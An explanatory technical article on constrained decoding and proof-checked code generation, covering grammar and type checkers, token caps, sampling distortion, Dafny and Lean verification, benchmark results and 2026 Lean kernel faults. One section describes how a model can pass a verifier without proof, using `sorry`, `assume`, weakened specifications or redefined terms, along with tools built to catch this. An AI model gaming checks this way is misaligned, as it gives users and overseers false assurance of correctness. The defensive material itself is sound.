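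Without a separator, the checker can allow output that can never become valid. Suppose a grammar accepts either a single number or a plus sign followed by two numbers, and spaces are illegal. No valid text can start with a plus sign, because two adjacent numbers, such as 1 and 2, merge into 12. But the parser can read a plus sign at the start, so the checker would allow one.

Park and colleagues' construction already depended on this assumption without stating it. Python and YAML, a format for configuration files, may violate it because their indentation carries meaning. For a simplified version of JSON, Bhat and colleagues proved that all the assumptions hold when the separator is a line break. A space wouldn't work as the separator because it can occur inside a quoted string.

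### The bug that the proof exposed

While proving the lexer correct, Bhat and colleagues found an error in the published design. The error appears with terminals of the form `(ab)*a`, which means any number of copies of `ab` followed by `a` (`a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on).

An automaton for this pattern needs two states. It starts in q₀, moves to q₁ when it reads `a`, and returns to q₀ when it reads `b`. Only q₁ marks a complete terminal. The published design also had to allow the end token before any text, so it includes a rule that generation may end in q₀. But the automaton is also in q₀ after reading `ab`, so the checker would allow the output to end there, even though `ab` is not a valid terminal.

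Adding a separate starting state that the automaton never returns to fixes the error. Ending is then legal before any text, and the special rule no longer applies after `ab`. The error is easy to miss in testing because it affects only terminals whose automaton can return to its starting state. Attempting the proof revealed the error because the lexer's specification and the program disagreed on this case.

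The theorem covers the corrected Lean program, not the faster Python tool. One search in the Lean version takes exponential time because Bhat and colleagues preferred a simple proof to a fast program. Each new grammar needs its own proof that the assumptions hold, and the theorem doesn't show that the lexer and parser describe the language the user intended. Users must also trust Lean itself and the code that applies the checker's decisions to the model's probabilities.

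A grammar also covers only syntax. A grammatical program can still add a number to a list, and ruling out that error requires type constraints.

### A viable prefix may never be finished

The theorem guarantees that a valid continuation always exists, but not that the model will ever generate it. In the grammar of sums, a model could generate opening brackets forever, and it would never produce an output even though each prefix would be viable.

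Generation may never end even when every allowed token keeps a fixed positive probability. Suppose a constrained model starts by writing an opening bracket. While any bracket is open, it opens another with probability 2/3 or closes one with probability 1/3, and it stops when all of them are closed. Let x be the probability that it ever closes a given bracket. It either closes the bracket immediately or opens another and then has to close both, so x = 1/3 + (2/3)x². The solutions are 1/2 and 1. The smaller one is correct because the model opens brackets more often than it closes them, so half of all runs never end.

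Du and colleagues' proof that transformers eventually stop doesn't help here, because the checker removes the end token whenever the text is incomplete.

In practice, systems stop at a maximum number of tokens, which can cut off a viable prefix before it is complete. *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models* (Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco, 2026) treats this cap as a rule that forces the end token at length n. It proves that the outputs possible under caps of all lengths are exactly the prefixes that the model can reach. With a cap, the output is therefore guaranteed to be grammatical only if the model generated the end token without being forced to by the cap.

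The failure is common when the cap is tight. In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) gave two small models 100 JSON tasks and capped the output at 10% above the length of the reference answer. Three existing constrained decoders produced valid JSON in 1% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and the search method. Most failures occurred because the models used up tokens on spaces and line breaks. Asking for compact output in the prompt helped only slightly.

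### Building the cap into the induction

The remedy is to strengthen the property that each step preserves, so that a prefix must have a completion that fits within the remaining tokens. Suppose the text is `((1` and two tokens remain before the end token. The shortest completion is `))`, so the checker must allow only `)`. A plus sign would still give a viable prefix, but it would need at least three more tokens, and only one would remain.

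If the shortest completion fits within the token allowance at the start, then by induction the checker can allow at least one token at every step. This is because the first token of a shortest completion uses one token of the allowance and leaves a remainder that still fits. The text is therefore complete by the time the allowance runs out.

TruncProof, Kato and Tarashima's method, uses precomputed values for each part of the grammar to estimate how many more tokens the output needs. It works for a restricted class of grammars that includes JSON. In their tests, all of its outputs were valid. But with greedy decoding, only 21% of one model's outputs and 2% of the other's matched the reference answer exactly. The decoder doesn't consider the token limit until it begins to block tokens, and by then the model may have to close the structure with important content missing. A search that tried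 many continuations before choosing each token raised these figures to 58% and 41%, but took 11 to 20 times as long.

*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit et al., 2026) extends the idea to all context-free grammars. Its decoder keeps several candidate texts at once, and the induction shows that at least one of them is finished or can still finish in time. If the decoder can't establish at the start that some valid output fits, it reports this instead of returning an invalid one. The method needs more preparation. For the database language SQL, computing the table took 3 hours and 40 minutes and covered queries nested up to three deep.

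With a cap of 120 tokens, this decoder produced valid JSON in every test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, while five existing constrained decoders did so in 88% to 96% of tests. Raising the cap to as much as 4,096 tokens could bring the existing decoders to 100% valid syntax, but their outputs matched the required fields and data types hardly any more often. Collura and colleagues attribute this to decoders that can determine when opening a new structure is legal but have no signal for when to start closing the open ones.

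### Dead ends from truncated sampling

Even if the checker is complete, generation can also get stuck with no token to choose when a system truncates the distribution before applying the grammar. With top-k sampling, for example, the grammar may block all k remaining tokens. The prefix is still viable, but truncation has removed every token that could validly continue it.

Iturbide and colleagues prompted GPT-2 for a number between 0 and 1 and required the form `0.` followed by digits. When they kept only the 200 most likely tokens at each step and then applied the grammar, about 43% of runs reached a point where no legal token remained. Applying the grammar before truncating avoids this, because a complete checker leaves at least one token and top-k sampling then keeps at least one of those.

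Their own solution keeps the original order and backtracks when generation reaches a dead end. The procedure returns to the previous prefix, permanently blocks the token that led there, and samples again. Every output that the original system could have finished remains possible, although the probabilities of those outputs change. In the experiment, the chance of a dead end fell towards zero as the procedure blocked more of these tokens.

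### Filling gaps in any order

A diffusion language model starts with a row of empty positions and fills them in over several rounds, in any order rather than from left to right. Its partial output is a text with gaps instead of a prefix, so an ordinary parser can't check it. The induction still works if every step leaves some way to fill the remaining gaps and get a grammatical text.

*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) gives a way to decide whether the gaps in a partial program can be filled to make a grammatical one. In the partial program `int □ () { □ 2; }`, each box is a gap. The texts that can result from filling the gaps, such as `int main() {return 2;}`, form a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognise them. A grammatical completion exists exactly when this regular language and the programming language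 have a string in common.

A standard way to check whether the gaps can be filled is to build a new grammar for the strings that the original grammar can produce and the automaton accepts. Each placeholder in the new grammar combines a placeholder A from the original with two automaton states, p and q. It produces the strings that A can produce and that take the automaton from p to q. A program then marks every placeholder that can produce a finished string, beginning with the simplest. If the program marks the starting placeholder, the gaps can be filled. The new grammar can be very large, so Mündler and colleagues construct only the parts that the search reaches.

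They tested four diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on C++ tasks. Without constraints, 11% to 41% of outputs were valid under their grammar. With constraints, 19% to 59% were valid, and in most of the other runs the system stopped after too many rejected tokens. For these runs, it could use a random completion from the search, which is grammatical but not necessarily useful. This raised the share of valid outputs above 99%, but only 5% to 15% of the final programs passed their functional tests, slightly more than without constraints.

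The method of Mündler and colleagues also treats each gap as if it could hold any number of tokens, whereas a diffusion model has a fixed number of empty positions. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this leads to dead ends. Suppose a model writing C has produced `for (`, then one empty position, and proposes `)` next. A `for` statement needs at least two semicolons between its brackets, which normally take two tokens. The method accepts the closing bracket because a longer gap could hold both semicolons, but the model has only one position to fill.

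Zhang and colleagues therefore check specific ways of filling the positions. A diffusion model predicts tokens for all empty positions at once, so their method draws ten possible fillings from these predictions and gives each to an ordinary parser. The method accepts the proposed token if at least one filling produces a viable prefix. This check is sound, because a successful filling shows that the gaps can be filled, but it is incomplete, because all ten fillings may fail when another would work. In a preliminary test on partial programs with a valid completion, ten fillings were enough in 98.1% of cases for one model and 97.3% for another. If the check rejects five proposals in a row, the method falls back on the last filling that passed.

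On four diffusion models, at least 99% of single attempts at JSON were valid, compared with 92% to 95% for the earlier method. For Java, only 91% to 93% were valid. The check ensures that some continuation exists beyond the last filled position, but not that it fits in the 256 positions available, and Java programs were sometimes too long.

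## Can constrained generation guarantee more than syntax, and what does it cost?

The induction behind constrained decoding works for any property, as long as a checker can determine whether a partial output still has a valid completion. Fast checkers can do this for grammars, but few of the errors in generated code are syntax errors. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had six open-weight models write TypeScript programs. About 94% of the errors that stopped these programs from compiling were type errors, and the rest were syntax errors.

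A type is a kind of value, such as a number, a string or a function. TypeScript's type rules determine which operations are legal on values of each type. A context-free grammar can't enforce these rules, because whether `x()` is legal depends on how the program declared `x`, perhaps hundreds of lines earlier.

### Searching for a route to the required type

Suppose a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string. The prefix is still viable, because adding `.toString()` turns the number into a string. Adding `, 10)` would be syntactically valid but would pass `parseInt` a number. In tests, CodeLlama 34B made this mistake when it wrote without type constraints.

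To decide such cases, Mündler and colleagues search a graph in which each node is a type and each arrow is code that can follow an expression. The arrow `.toString` leads from "number" to "function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string". Because this route exists, the checker allows `.toString`.

This search is part of a prefix automaton, a machine that reads the program character by character and keeps track of the declared variables and their types. Every state it can reach has a path to an accepting state, so any text it can read is a viable prefix. The checker therefore only needs to test whether the automaton can read the text so far.

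The graph of types can be infinite. Every TypeScript value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself, so `f.valueOf`, `f.valueOf.valueOf` and so on have ever more complex types. To make sure the search halts, Mündler and colleagues skip most types that are more complex than those at its start and goal. The checker is sound because any route the search finds is real, but it is incomplete because it can miss a route through a skipped type and block a valid program.

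The soundness proof covers a small typed language that resembles the core of TypeScript. The TypeScript version adds arrays, loops and other features, and the evidence for these is about 400 unit tests and comparisons with the official compiler.

On HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming tasks, type constraints reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by an average of 75% and 52%, respectively. Perfect syntax constraints would have reduced it by only 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms; for one model, it rose from 69.5% to 71.2%. Median generation time rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

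Most of the remaining failures were programs that the model never finished writing. In one case, the checker stopped CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and kept adding operations until time ran out.

### When an exact checker is impossible

A finished output can be easy to check even when no algorithm can always decide whether a prefix can be extended to a valid output. Suppose a valid output consists of a program that takes no input, followed by a full record of a run in which it halts. An algorithm can check a finished output by going through the record step by step. But a prefix containing only the program can be extended to a valid output exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

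*ChopChop* considers a prefix viable if the set of programs that could still result from it contains one with the required property. Checking this is undecidable in general. Even for the type rules in *ChopChop*'s subset of TypeScript, no checker can be both sound and complete.

Designers therefore have to choose which kind of error to accept. An incomplete checker, such as the one Mündler and colleagues built, blocks some valid programs, but every prefix it allows can still be completed into a valid program. An unsound checker, such as *ChopChop*'s type checker, allows some prefixes that cannot be. The system can still guarantee its outputs if it checks each finished program and discards those that fail, because checking a finished program is decidable.

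*ChopChop* users supply a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that remove unwanted programs from a set. Suppose the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. *ChopChop* blocks `+` because it would complete the number 2, which is even. It allows another `2` because the output could still become `1+221`. The set of possible sums is infinite, but it has a finite description that refers to itself, much like the rule `E ::= N | E + N`. The pruner works through this description case by case, and *ChopChop* then tests whether any program is left.

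One application of *ChopChop* is making a model rewrite a program without changing what the program computes. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so *ChopChop* accepts only programs it can derive from the original with a fixed list of rewrite rules, such as x + y → y + x. This is sound if the rules are, but it excludes equivalent programs that can't be derived with those rules.

The tests used ten rewriting tasks in a small invented language, each run at five temperatures. With prompts that asked for clearly marked code, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7b succeeded in 0 of 50 runs without constraints, 1 of 50 with a grammar and 45 of 50 with the equivalence constraint. CodeLlama-13B succeeded in 13, 15 and 38 runs, respectively. The constrained runs that failed did not finish a program within their limits.

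### Scripts that cannot crash

A well-typed program can still crash or run forever. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, ruled this out for scripts that a model writes while someone is playing a video game. They designed sLua, a restricted version of the scripting language Lua with no recursion, null values or resizable lists. The system stops any `while` loop after 100 iterations. A constrained decoder ensures that scripts follow sLua's grammar, use only variables that exist and respect their types.

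Their theorem states that every script the decoder finishes will halt and run without errors in the game. The proof that scripts halt is an induction on their structure:

- An `if` statement halts because each of its branches is a shorter piece of code that halts.
- A `while` loop halts because its body halts and runs at most 100 times.
- A call to a function in the script halts because that function can refer only to functions defined before it, so calls can't go round in a circle.
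- A call to one of the game's own functions halts because the designers wrote those functions to accept any arguments of the right types.

The restrictions on the language make this proof possible, and the proof applies to scripts written by any model. The last case is an assumption about the game's code, which is part of the trusted base. The theorem also sets no practical time limit, since six nested loops of 100 rounds each would take 10¹² rounds. A script that runs without errors may still not do what the player asked for.

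Li and colleagues tested the system on sets of related scripts. The only failures were runs that had not finished after 1,500 tokens, usually because the model was repeating itself. They attribute this to the way constraints distort the model's probabilities.

### How masking changes the probabilities

Suppose a model gives `a` probability 0.9 and `b` probability 0.1 as its first token. Only 1% of its continuations after `a` are valid, compared with 90% after `b`. The checker allows both tokens because each has some valid completion.

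| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Probability of both | Share with masking | Share among the model's valid outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `a` | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| `b` | 0.1 | 90% | 0.090 | 10% | 91% |

The last column follows from 0.009/(0.009 + 0.090) = 1/11. Masking, which only sets the probabilities of blocked tokens to zero, still picks `a` 90% of the time and then forces the model into endings it rarely generates otherwise. This makes valid outputs starting with `a` 100 times as likely as before, but those starting with `b` only 1.1 times as likely. True conditioning, which keeps the model's own distribution over valid outputs, multiplies both by 10.1. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal as preserving the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs.

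Masking and true conditioning can give very different probabilities even with a simple grammar. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model gives all strings of five binary digits equal probability, and the grammar accepts only `00000` and the 16 strings that start with 1. Masking produces `00000` half the time, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the grammar then allows only zeros. True conditioning produces it 1/17 of the time.

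In general, let F(w) be the probability that the unconstrained model would turn prefix w into a valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this quantity expected future grammaticality. The correct probability of the next token v is

p(v | w, valid) = p(v | w) · F(wv) / F(w)

Masking depends only on whether F(wv) is zero or positive. Calculating its exact value would require adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is usually impractical.

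*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, there are a model and a check, both fast to compute, for which no fast token-by-token model can exactly match the original model's distribution conditioned on passing the check. As in the halting example, the proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a check that accepts only correct solutions. The conditional distribution gives a puzzle positive probability only if it has a solution, so a fast way to compute that distribution would also be a fast way to decide whether any such puzzle can be solved.

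Sampling from the model's true conditional distribution doesn't necessarily produce better outputs than masking. If `a` starts the right answer but the model often formats that answer incorrectly, masking will give the right answer more often.

### Ways to restore the distribution

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, which draws whole outputs from the unconstrained model until one passes the check. The accepted outputs follow exactly the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs. Because the method checks only whole outputs, it works even when no algorithm can decide whether a prefix can be extended to a valid one. The average number of draws is 1 divided by the probability that an output is valid, or about ten in the example with `a` and `b`. When Kim and colleagues required a 30-token text from a small model to contain the string "amazing", it took about 435 draws.

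**Learning from failures.** Grammar-aligned decoding aims to sample from the conditional distribution while working token by token. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* describes its algorithm, ASAp, which initially treats every allowed prefix as certain to lead to a valid output. ASAp then subtracts the probability of each invalid continuation it finds from its estimate of F. In the example, its estimate for `a` would gradually fall from 1 towards 0.01. Early outputs are valid, but their distribution is still distorted. Li and colleagues considered the method unworkable for sLua because there are too many possible programs for past samples to cover.

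According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), masking and ASAp differ only in how far they go back when they find an error. Masking goes back one token, while ASAp restarts the whole output. The paper proposes going back a random distance, most often to a recent point where the model was uncertain, which trades some accuracy for speed.

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods instead start with a valid output and revise it repeatedly, so that the distribution of the results approaches the correct one. Kim and colleagues tried one such method and found it converged very slowly. Each revision took at least as much computation as a full round of rejection sampling.

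**Training a better starting point.** Kim and colleagues' own method, GUARD, first trains a second model to imitate the conditional distribution, then applies rejection sampling to that model's outputs. The final check guarantees validity however badly the training went. Let g be the correct distribution, a′ the trained model, A the share of its outputs that pass the check, and g′ the distribution of those outputs. Every valid output y has g′(y) = a′(y)/A. Taking logarithms and averaging over g gives

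D(g, a′) = D(g, g′) + log(1/A)

where D(g, a′) is the average of log(g/a′) over outputs drawn from g, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that reduces the left side limits both the distortion and the number of rejected outputs. If D(g, a′) is 1, for example, at least 37% of outputs pass.

In the "amazing" experiment, GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%. In another, which required a happy ending to a story with an unhappy beginning, the rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. Asking for "amazing" in the prompt also raised acceptance, but the texts became more alike and the word usually came near the start. GUARD's main drawback is that each new constraint requires more training, which used 800,000 samples in the "amazing" comparison.

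| Method | Distribution of the valid outputs | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | Can be far from the model's own | A prefix checker |
| Rejection sampling | Exact | Many draws if valid outputs are rare |
| ASAp | Exact only in the limit | Many samples before the estimates are good |
| Approximately aligned decoding | Approximate | Some repeated generation |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Exact only in the limit | Many revisions per output |
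| GUARD | Approximate, with a bound | Training for each constraint |

*GrammarRL* (2026) describes training the model with masking switched on and rewarding it for good complete outputs. This adapts the model to the constraint instead of preserving its original distribution.

### Do constraints improve the code?

Mündler and colleagues' results suggest that constraints help slightly. However, the researchers kept any program that compiled without constraints, and generated a new one under constraints only when the first failed to compile. Some of the gain may therefore come from the second attempt.

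*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same type checker to every program from the start. The study generated about 104,000 programs using the same six models at three temperatures, with ten runs per setting and a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. Unconstrained models passed significantly more tests in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. On HumanEval at the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 35.7% and 32.0%.

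Constraints helped some weaker models produce code that compiled. But constrained runs often reached the time or token limit, which almost never happened without constraints.

The main cause seems to be the checker's incompleteness. Of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B generated without constraints, the checker rejected 982, or 23%. For example, it doesn't support calling a function before defining it. In one task, the model began a call to `isPalindrome` before defining it. The checker blocked the name after `is`, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The finished program was well typed but incorrect.

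Biagiola and colleagues then trained two of the models to write programs that the checker accepts. This raised Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0%. The training tasks came from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, so the gain might be smaller on other benchmarks.

To test incompleteness directly, they switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format for which they had a complete syntax checker, and removed single features from its grammar. The table shows the share of 100 tasks, averaged over ten runs, in which the output exactly matched the reference answer.

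| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space allowed before `=` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model a lot and made no difference to the strongest, which rarely made syntax errors anyway. Forbidding an optional space ruined the strongest model's results, mostly because its runs no longer finished in time. Forbidding comments had almost no effect. The damage therefore depends less on how much of the language a checker excludes than on how likely the model is to use the excluded part.

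These experiments used open-weight models with up to 80 billion parameters, which are less capable than the strongest current models. If the trend continues, complete constraints will rarely improve the strongest models' code in familiar languages, but incomplete ones can still make it worse. Constraints should help more in languages that a model has hardly seen, as with *ChopChop*'s invented language. For familiar languages, the fallback that Mündler and colleagues used is a sensible compromise because it applies the constraint only when the unconstrained program fails to compile.

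## What does a proof checker guarantee about a generated program?

A proof checker can handle much richer properties than constrained decoding, including what a program computes, because it checks only finished text. Constrained decoding has to check unfinished text, which works best for properties such as grammar and types. With a proof checker, the model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. The checker, an ordinary and often small program, accepts the pair only if every step of the proof follows the rules of a logic.

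When a proof checker verifies each program, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. *SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. However badly its individual parts perform, the system returns only verified programs, and it returns nothing if Dafny rejects every attempt. A less capable model therefore gives users fewer verified programs, but the guarantee on each one is the same.

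*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of tool. With a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof's author controls the whole argument and the machine checks each step. With a verification language, such as Dafny or Verus (for Rust programs), the programmer puts the specification and some hints in the program itself, and an automatic solver handles the routine logic. This makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express.

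### A short verified function

The Dafny function below adds up the first n odd numbers. For n = 4, it computes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. It is adapted from an example in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026).

```
method OddSum(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * k
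  {
    total := total + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which the input must meet. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which must hold when the function returns. Together they form the specification. The two `invariant` lines are hints for the verifier, stating facts that must be true before the loop starts and after every iteration. They have no effect when the program runs.

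Dafny has to establish four things:

- The invariants hold at the start. Both `k` and `total` are 0, so total = k², and 0 ≤ k ≤ n follows from the precondition.
- Each round preserves the invariants. If total = k² and k < n, the new total is k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². The new k is k + 1, which is still at most n.
- The invariants give the postcondition at the end. The loop stops when k ≥ n, and the first invariant gives k ≤ n. So k = n, and total = n².
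- The loop does end, because n − k falls by 1 in each round and the loop stops when it reaches 0.

The first two checks are the base case and inductive step of a proof by induction on the number of rounds, so the result holds for every n. Dafny turns each check into a formula stating that the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails. A solver then tries to prove that no values satisfy the formula. Verus does the same with the Z3 solver, as *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) explains.

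If the model swaps the two lines inside the loop, each round adds 2 too much, so the second check fails. A test with n = 0 would still pass, because the loop never runs.

Dafny can also reject a correct function. Suppose the model writes the invariant `total >= 0` instead of `total == k * k`. This invariant is true in every round, but it doesn't imply that the final total is n², so the third check fails. A rejected program therefore comes with no guarantee, since it may be wrong or may be correct but lack a hint that Dafny needs. The model has to supply the right invariant, just as someone has to supply the extra claims in a grammar proof.

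### Structural induction on proofs

Proofs, like programs, have a grammar. A proof starts from axioms and derives each new statement from earlier ones by a rule. For example, one rule lets us derive B from A and "if A then B". Another lets us conclude that a property holds after a loop if it held before the loop and each iteration preserves it.

To show that such a logic is sound, one proves that its axioms are true and that each rule derives only true statements from true ones. It follows by structural induction that every provable statement is true. The bracket proof used the same method, with balance in place of truth. The loop rule needs a second induction, on the number of times the loop runs. So if the checker implements the logic correctly, every program it accepts meets its specification.

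By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so any soundness proof for it has to assume something stronger. Errors in how the checker's code implements the logic are a much more common problem in practice.

### How often do models get a certificate?

Success rates depend heavily on what a benchmark supplies. DafnyBench supplies 782 programs with their specifications, and the model must restore the missing invariants and other hints. Breen and colleagues built a harder benchmark, LCB-Pro-Dafny, from 250 programming-competition problems, for which the model must also write the program. For Verus, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (*VeriContest*, 2026) asked models to prove that 1,006 correct solutions to competition problems meet their specifications, and *KVerus* (2026) tested a specialised proof-writing system. For Lean, *P³*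 (2026) tested general coding agents on the 189 tasks of the VERINA benchmark, and Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (*EUREKA*, 2026) tested a public proof-writing service on VERINA and two other sets.

| Date | System | Task | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Original DafnyBench study | Restore hints in Dafny programs | 68.0% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, one attempt | Prove VeriContest's Verus programs | 13.8% |
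| May 2026 | KVerus | Prove 313 single-file Verus programs | 80.2% |
| June 2026 | AxDafny | Restore hints in Dafny programs | 92.7% |
| June 2026 | AxDafny | Write and prove LCB-Pro-Dafny programs | 56.4% |
| August 2026 | P³ with Claude Opus 4.7 | Write and prove VERINA programs in Lean | 74.6% |
| November 2026 | EUREKA | Prove VERINA's supplied programs in Lean | 99.5% |
| November 2026 | EUREKA | Write and prove 77 AlgoVeri programs in Lean | 100% |
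| November 2026 | EUREKA | Prove 600 separate claims about programs (NTP4VC) in Lean | 97.5% |

Much of the difference between these rates comes from whether the model can see the checker's error messages and try again. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote working Rust code for 97.5% of the problems. In a single attempt, however, it proved only 13.8% of the correct programs it was given, and it produced a correct specification, program and proof together for 6.8% of the problems. The median proof was 94 lines long, compared with 33 lines of code. On a subset of 200 problems, ten independent attempts raised the success rate for proofs to 20.5%, while ten rounds of repair with error messages raised it to 48.5%.

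AxDafny allows up to 20 rounds of repair. On LCB-Pro-Dafny, a single attempt by GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11.6% of problems. EUREKA sets no time limit and restarts failed runs from their saved work. It uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no special training for the task. Its average cost, including failed attempts, was less than 10 cents per task at list prices on each of the three program benchmarks.

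Verification still often fails on larger and harder programs. AxDafny verified 75% of the easy problems in LCB-Pro-Dafny but only 28% of the hard ones. KVerus proved 50 of 89 tasks from a memory allocator and 52 of 166 from CortenMM, another larger system. Nobody has reported results for EUREKA on those tasks, so it is unclear how much of this gap remains.

Breen and colleagues also ran the verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the competition's original tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed, 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. This is the result to expect from the guarantee, because the specifications covered what the programs compute but generally not how fast they run.

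A checker can sometimes show why no certificate is available. EUREKA failed to prove one VERINA task and 15 of the NTP4VC claims, but the checker accepted its refutations of the VERINA task and nine of the claims. Those ten statements were false as written, so they could not be proved. The other six claims remain open.

With a sound checker, retrying does not make the result less reliable. A single accepted proof is enough, even after a thousand rejections, whereas the voting scheme for the Towers of Hanoi needed the right answer to be the most frequent one. If the checker has a fault, however, each retry is another chance to trigger it.

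### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Mathematicians use the same scheme for results that a model helped find. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps from a space to itself whose coordinates are polynomials. It states that such a map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map changes volume near each point, is a nonzero constant.

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, with work leading to the counterexample. They verified the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and a Lean version appeared on the same day.

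A proof only has to establish that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map has no polynomial inverse. A checker can confirm both, so a reader doesn't need to know how the model arrived at the map.

### Keeping the model from changing the question

A model can get a file through a verifier without proving anything. Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny's `assume` makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. The model could also weaken the specification.

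AxDafny searches the output for such shortcuts and checks that the original preconditions and postconditions are still there. A second model looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term so that the specification becomes trivially true. This last check is weaker than the others because it relies on a model's judgement.

EUREKA uses Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers that compares the theorem, and every definition it depends on, with the user's original. Comparator rejects `sorry` and any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, then replays the proof in Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. This confirms that the model proved the statement it was given, but not that the statement expresses what the user wanted.

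The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Building a Lean file can run arbitrary code, so Comparator builds the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the code can't tamper with. The kernel then checks an exported copy of the proof outside the sandbox.

### What the proof takes for granted

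The trusted base is everything that the proof doesn't cover but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For Comparator, the manual lists Lean's logic, the kernel's code, Comparator itself, the sandbox and the theorem statement. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, adds the operating system and the hardware. The list doesn't include the model or the tactics (programs that help construct proofs), because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

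*Trust*, a guide for Lean users, explains that a proof about a program concerns its definition in Lean's logic. To apply the result to the compiled program, one also has to trust Lean's compiler, the C compiler that completes the compilation, and any hand-written code that replaces a Lean definition for speed. Dafny and Verus users have to trust the solver and the translation into formulas as well.

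Bhat and colleagues' Lean proof about constrained decoding depends on the same assumptions. These assumptions are usually safe, but in 2026 people found faults in several of these layers, often with the help of AI.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it.

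The disproof exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. In a post-mortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers trace the fault to inductive types, the feature that lets users define things by rules and prove facts about them by structural induction. An inductive type can be nested, like a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process a nested type, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If none of the original type's rules used a parameter, the auxiliary type lacked that parameter, and the kernel never checked it.

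An invalid expression in that position was enough to prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the kernel could accept a proof of anything. Lean's normal input route checks these expressions, so the trick works only for code that passes a definition directly to the kernel.

The false proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never checked. Nanoda did check it, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated fault, which was that it didn't verify the name of a type in a certain kind of expression. Someone else had already reported nanoda's fault, and its developers had fixed it a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the false proof.

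The failure was therefore in the code of two checkers, neither of which had been proved correct, and not in Lean's logic. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator offered no protection by itself because it replays proofs in the same faulty kernel.

A few days earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that exploiting this fault requires malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already make Lean accept a bad proof in simpler ways, and Comparator keeps it out of that process.

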